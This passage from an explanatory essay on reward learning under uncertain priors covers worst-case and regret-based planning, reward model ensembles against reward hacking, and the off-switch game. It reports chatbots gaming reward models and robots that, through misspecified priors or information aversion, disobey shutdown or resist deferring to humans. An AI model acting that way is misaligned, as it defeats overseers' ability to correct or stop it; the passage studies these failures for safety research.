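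In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing usually cost little but occasionally cost a great deal. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set α to 0.99. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. In another test, a demonstrator avoided red squares on a grid without showing how bad they were. The policy for the mean reward took a shortcut across red squares. With λ = 0, a version that measured return relative to the demonstrator's avoided them.

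On the grid, the method achieved both a higher expected return and a higher conditional value at risk than two earlier algorithms. But Brown and colleagues calculated these figures from the same posterior they used for planning, so the comparison can't show what happens when the prior is wrong. In the garden, the gravel route returns 0.5 under every hypothesis in the original posterior, so the method chooses it at every λ. If the person hates gravel, lowering λ doesn't protect them, because the posterior contains no reward function that reflects this.

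The method happens to protect somewhat against wrong weights, because conditional value at risk equals the lowest expected return over all distributions that multiply the posterior probabilities by at most 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.95 this factor is 20, enough to raise the probability of C from 0.024 to 0.486. This is a strange way to express doubt about a prior, because it adjusts the probability that the person likes grass, which the choices largely settled, as readily as the split between A and B, which they can't settle.

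Worst-case planning drops the weights. Lazzati and Metelli describe a method that minimises the largest regret over all reward functions in the feasible set. This regret would be infinite without limits on the rewards, so the method confines each reward to between −1 and 1. In the garden, the feasible set then includes someone who values the path at 0 and gravel at 1, and someone who values the path at 1 and gravel at −1. Both routes have a largest regret of 1.5, so the method ranks them equally.

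This method avoids errors from misjudging how likely A is compared with B, but its limits still act partly as a prior, because they exclude some reward functions completely and give full influence to the most extreme ones that remain. Lazzati and Metelli note that the bias from this particular set of limits is unclear and that the calculation is generally hard.

### Ensembles of reward models

Chatbot developers sometimes approximate a class of priors with an ensemble of several reward models, trained on the same preferences from different starting points. Each reward model's base model acts like its prior. Scoring each response by its lowest score in the ensemble resembles Γ-maximin but is more cautious, because the lowest score can come from a different reward model for each response. Preferences fix only the differences between scores, so the developer must first shift each model's scores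 to a common zero.

Conservative scoring aims to reduce reward hacking, in which a chatbot earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. Optimising a flawed reward too hard lowers the true quality of responses. Conservative scoring practically eliminated this decline when they picked the best of many sampled responses. When they trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, conservative scoring reduced the decline, and combining it with a small penalty for departing from the original chatbot prevented the decline.

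*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles built from base models pretrained with different seeds. Both did better than a single reward model, and varying the pretraining seed helped more. This fits the idea that the base model supplies the prior.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. All the reward models in an ensemble shared some errors, such as favouring answers formatted as lists, so even the lowest score was too high for such answers. An ensemble built only on Llama would probably also miss much of the disagreement that Christian and colleagues found between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models. Mixing model families would help with that, but not with biases in the shared preference data. An ensemble reveals uncertainty only where its reward models disagree,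 so a developer can't treat agreement among a few of them as a bound over all acceptable priors.

### Why uncertainty might make a system accept correction

The value of asking is also the basis of an argument about AI safety. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

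If the human allows the action exactly when U is positive, the robot's gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Neth (2025) recounts an example from Stuart Russell in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An assistant considers booking an expensive hotel whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, the owner approves 60 per cent of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18.

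The robot's incentive shrinks as it becomes more confident. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that differs from the robot's own best guess. The first term rewards uncertainty, provided that the human's decision tracks U, while the second counts the cost of overruling a guess that is good on average. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then becomes ineffective. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its variance matched that of the correct posterior.

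Benavoli and colleagues tested the argument with robots that learned a human's utility from 30 noisy preferences. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only the posterior mode never deferred to the human. Robots that kept an approximate posterior sometimes deferred, at similar rates across three approximations. Reducing a posterior to one reward function therefore also removes the robot's incentive to defer.

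### The reply that the prior must be right

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a shutdown button should work even when other parts of the system, including the prior, are faulty. In Carey's example, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function 10 per cent of the time, and the robot doesn't consider that this could happen. In half of those cases it takes an action worth −50 to the human, even when told to shut down. The average loss from these actions is 2.5, while no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human would do better without the robot. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey notes that an erroneous prior would cause the same problem.

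Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when humans make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences with a correct model does better than one that always obeys. But in simulations where the true reward had ten features, a robot whose model left some out was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually reached the best performance.

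Leaving out a feature gives zero prior probability to every reward function that uses it, so the robot attributes orders that depend on that feature to human error. Neth argues, relatedly, that the off-switch argument was supposed to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, but that they may find the correct prior just as hard to specify.

### What a class of priors changes

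The off-switch argument requires the robot to believe that its action might be harmful. A single prior can mistakenly rule out harm, and the robot then gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide. An ε-contamination class that includes harmful possibilities restores the incentive to wait. If the delay does no harm and the human decides correctly, waiting is better than acting immediately under some priors in the class and worse under none, so both Γ-maximin and Γ-minimax regret choose it.

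The class of priors helps only if it includes the kind of error that has occurred. Carey's reversed sign is in the code that turns the unknown parameters into rewards, so changing the prior over those parameters does not remove the error. Similarly, changing the weights on a model's ten known features cannot account for an eleventh that the model omits.

Milli and colleagues suggest testing for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders and checks how often its own inference would have led to the same actions. If those actions often differ from the orders, it keeps obeying. In their simulations, a test on ten orders improved the performance of robots with missing features. The test wouldn't catch the robot in Carey's example, which mistakes two actions for one, predicts every order perfectly and always carries out the worse action.

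Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate rewards for safety and for the task, with safety always taking priority. It argues that no single reward function can guarantee every property we want from a correctable system across all the environments it considers. Benavoli and colleagues also give shutdown instructions strict priority. Errors in the prior over task rewards affect this kind of protection less, but the robot must still recognise the instruction and be unable to bypass it.

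The argument also assumes that the human's decisions reflect their preferences, and even a small error rate can make asking the worse choice. Suppose the hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable owner is worth only 40.5. Neth calculates that booking without asking is better if the answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

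A wide class of priors can make this problem worse. In the garden, if the person answers according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, following the answer is best only when A's probability is between 0.378 and 0.622. The ε-contamination range lies within these limits, but the range for the density-ratio class with k = 2, from 0.323 to 0.656, extends beyond both. For this class, Γ-maximin selects the gravel route without asking, because following the answer has an expected return of only 0.472 under the least favourable prior. Γ-minimax regret still favours following the answer, because its largest regret is 0.028, compared with 0.156 for gravel.

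Neth distinguishes deferring to a human from learning from one. When A's probability is 0.323, an answer of "path" raises it only to 0.440, so an assistant free to ignore the answer would still choose gravel. Hearing the answer does no harm, but being required to follow it lowers expected utility by 0.028. A robot that values information may therefore still resist letting the human make the final decision.

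The class also needs to cover how the human decides. Benavoli and colleagues object that an earlier model of an irrational human, who minimises their own utility, is unrealistic. Such a human is the anti-rational demonstrator discussed earlier, and obeying them would be harmful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the action as a random choice by Nature, which makes explicit that the result depends on the distribution of that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for robot policies that work across a class of human policies, which would add a set of behaviour models to the set of priors.

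### Objections to set-based rules

Worst-case rules are usually criticised as too cautious. Watson and Holmes criticise Abraham Wald's original minimax rule, which considers the worst possible state of the world, for being extremely pessimistic in every situation. Γ-maximin considers only the worst prior in the class, but it can be just as pessimistic when the class is wide. If the split between A and B can take any value, A's probability could be zero, so Γ-maximin would take the gravel route to save any amount of time, however small. Γ-minimax regret would take it only if the time saved were worth more than 0.488, the same threshold as under the original posterior. An analyst who finds Γ-maximin too cautious can therefore change the rule or narrow the class.

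An assistant that uses Γ-maximin can also give up reward to avoid information. In the earlier dilation example, observing five unrelated choices reduced the lowest probability that the person prefers gravel to sand from 0.45 to 0.40. If the assistant could take either a certain reward of 0.44 or a gamble that yields 1 if the person prefers gravel and 0 otherwise, it would give up as much as 0.01 to avoid observing those choices. Neth cites this kind of aversion to information as a reason a robot with imprecise probabilities might not defer.

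The assistant can avoid this by committing to a complete plan in advance, since ignoring the observations is one of the available plans. The analyst can also use a density-ratio class, which avoids dilation in this example.

Rules that allow several options can be inconsistent in another way. Under E-admissibility, an assistant that plans to take the path may switch to gravel. If someone then offers it the path with a penalty of 0.05, it may switch again, because that option is still better than gravel under some priors. The assistant would then have an option that is worse than its original plan under every prior. To prevent this, it can remember the options it has given up and refuse any new option that is worse than one of them under every prior in the class.

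The remaining objection is that E-admissibility and maximality can leave an assistant unable to act, since they don't settle whether to take the path or the gravel route. An assistant can combine them with a second rule, such as minimizing Γ-minimax regret or using the original prior, and ask first when asking takes little enough time and effort. In the garden, the largest possible regret from either route is 0.080, so a long delay would be hard to justify.

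Sometimes the person has no settled preference either. Benavoli and colleagues consider people who care about several things and can't always rank two options. If forced to choose, they may choose differently on different occasions, and a model with a single reward function will treat the variation as error. Asking again won't help, because the person has no ranking to report. The assistant can let the person leave the options unranked, in which case either route is acceptable.
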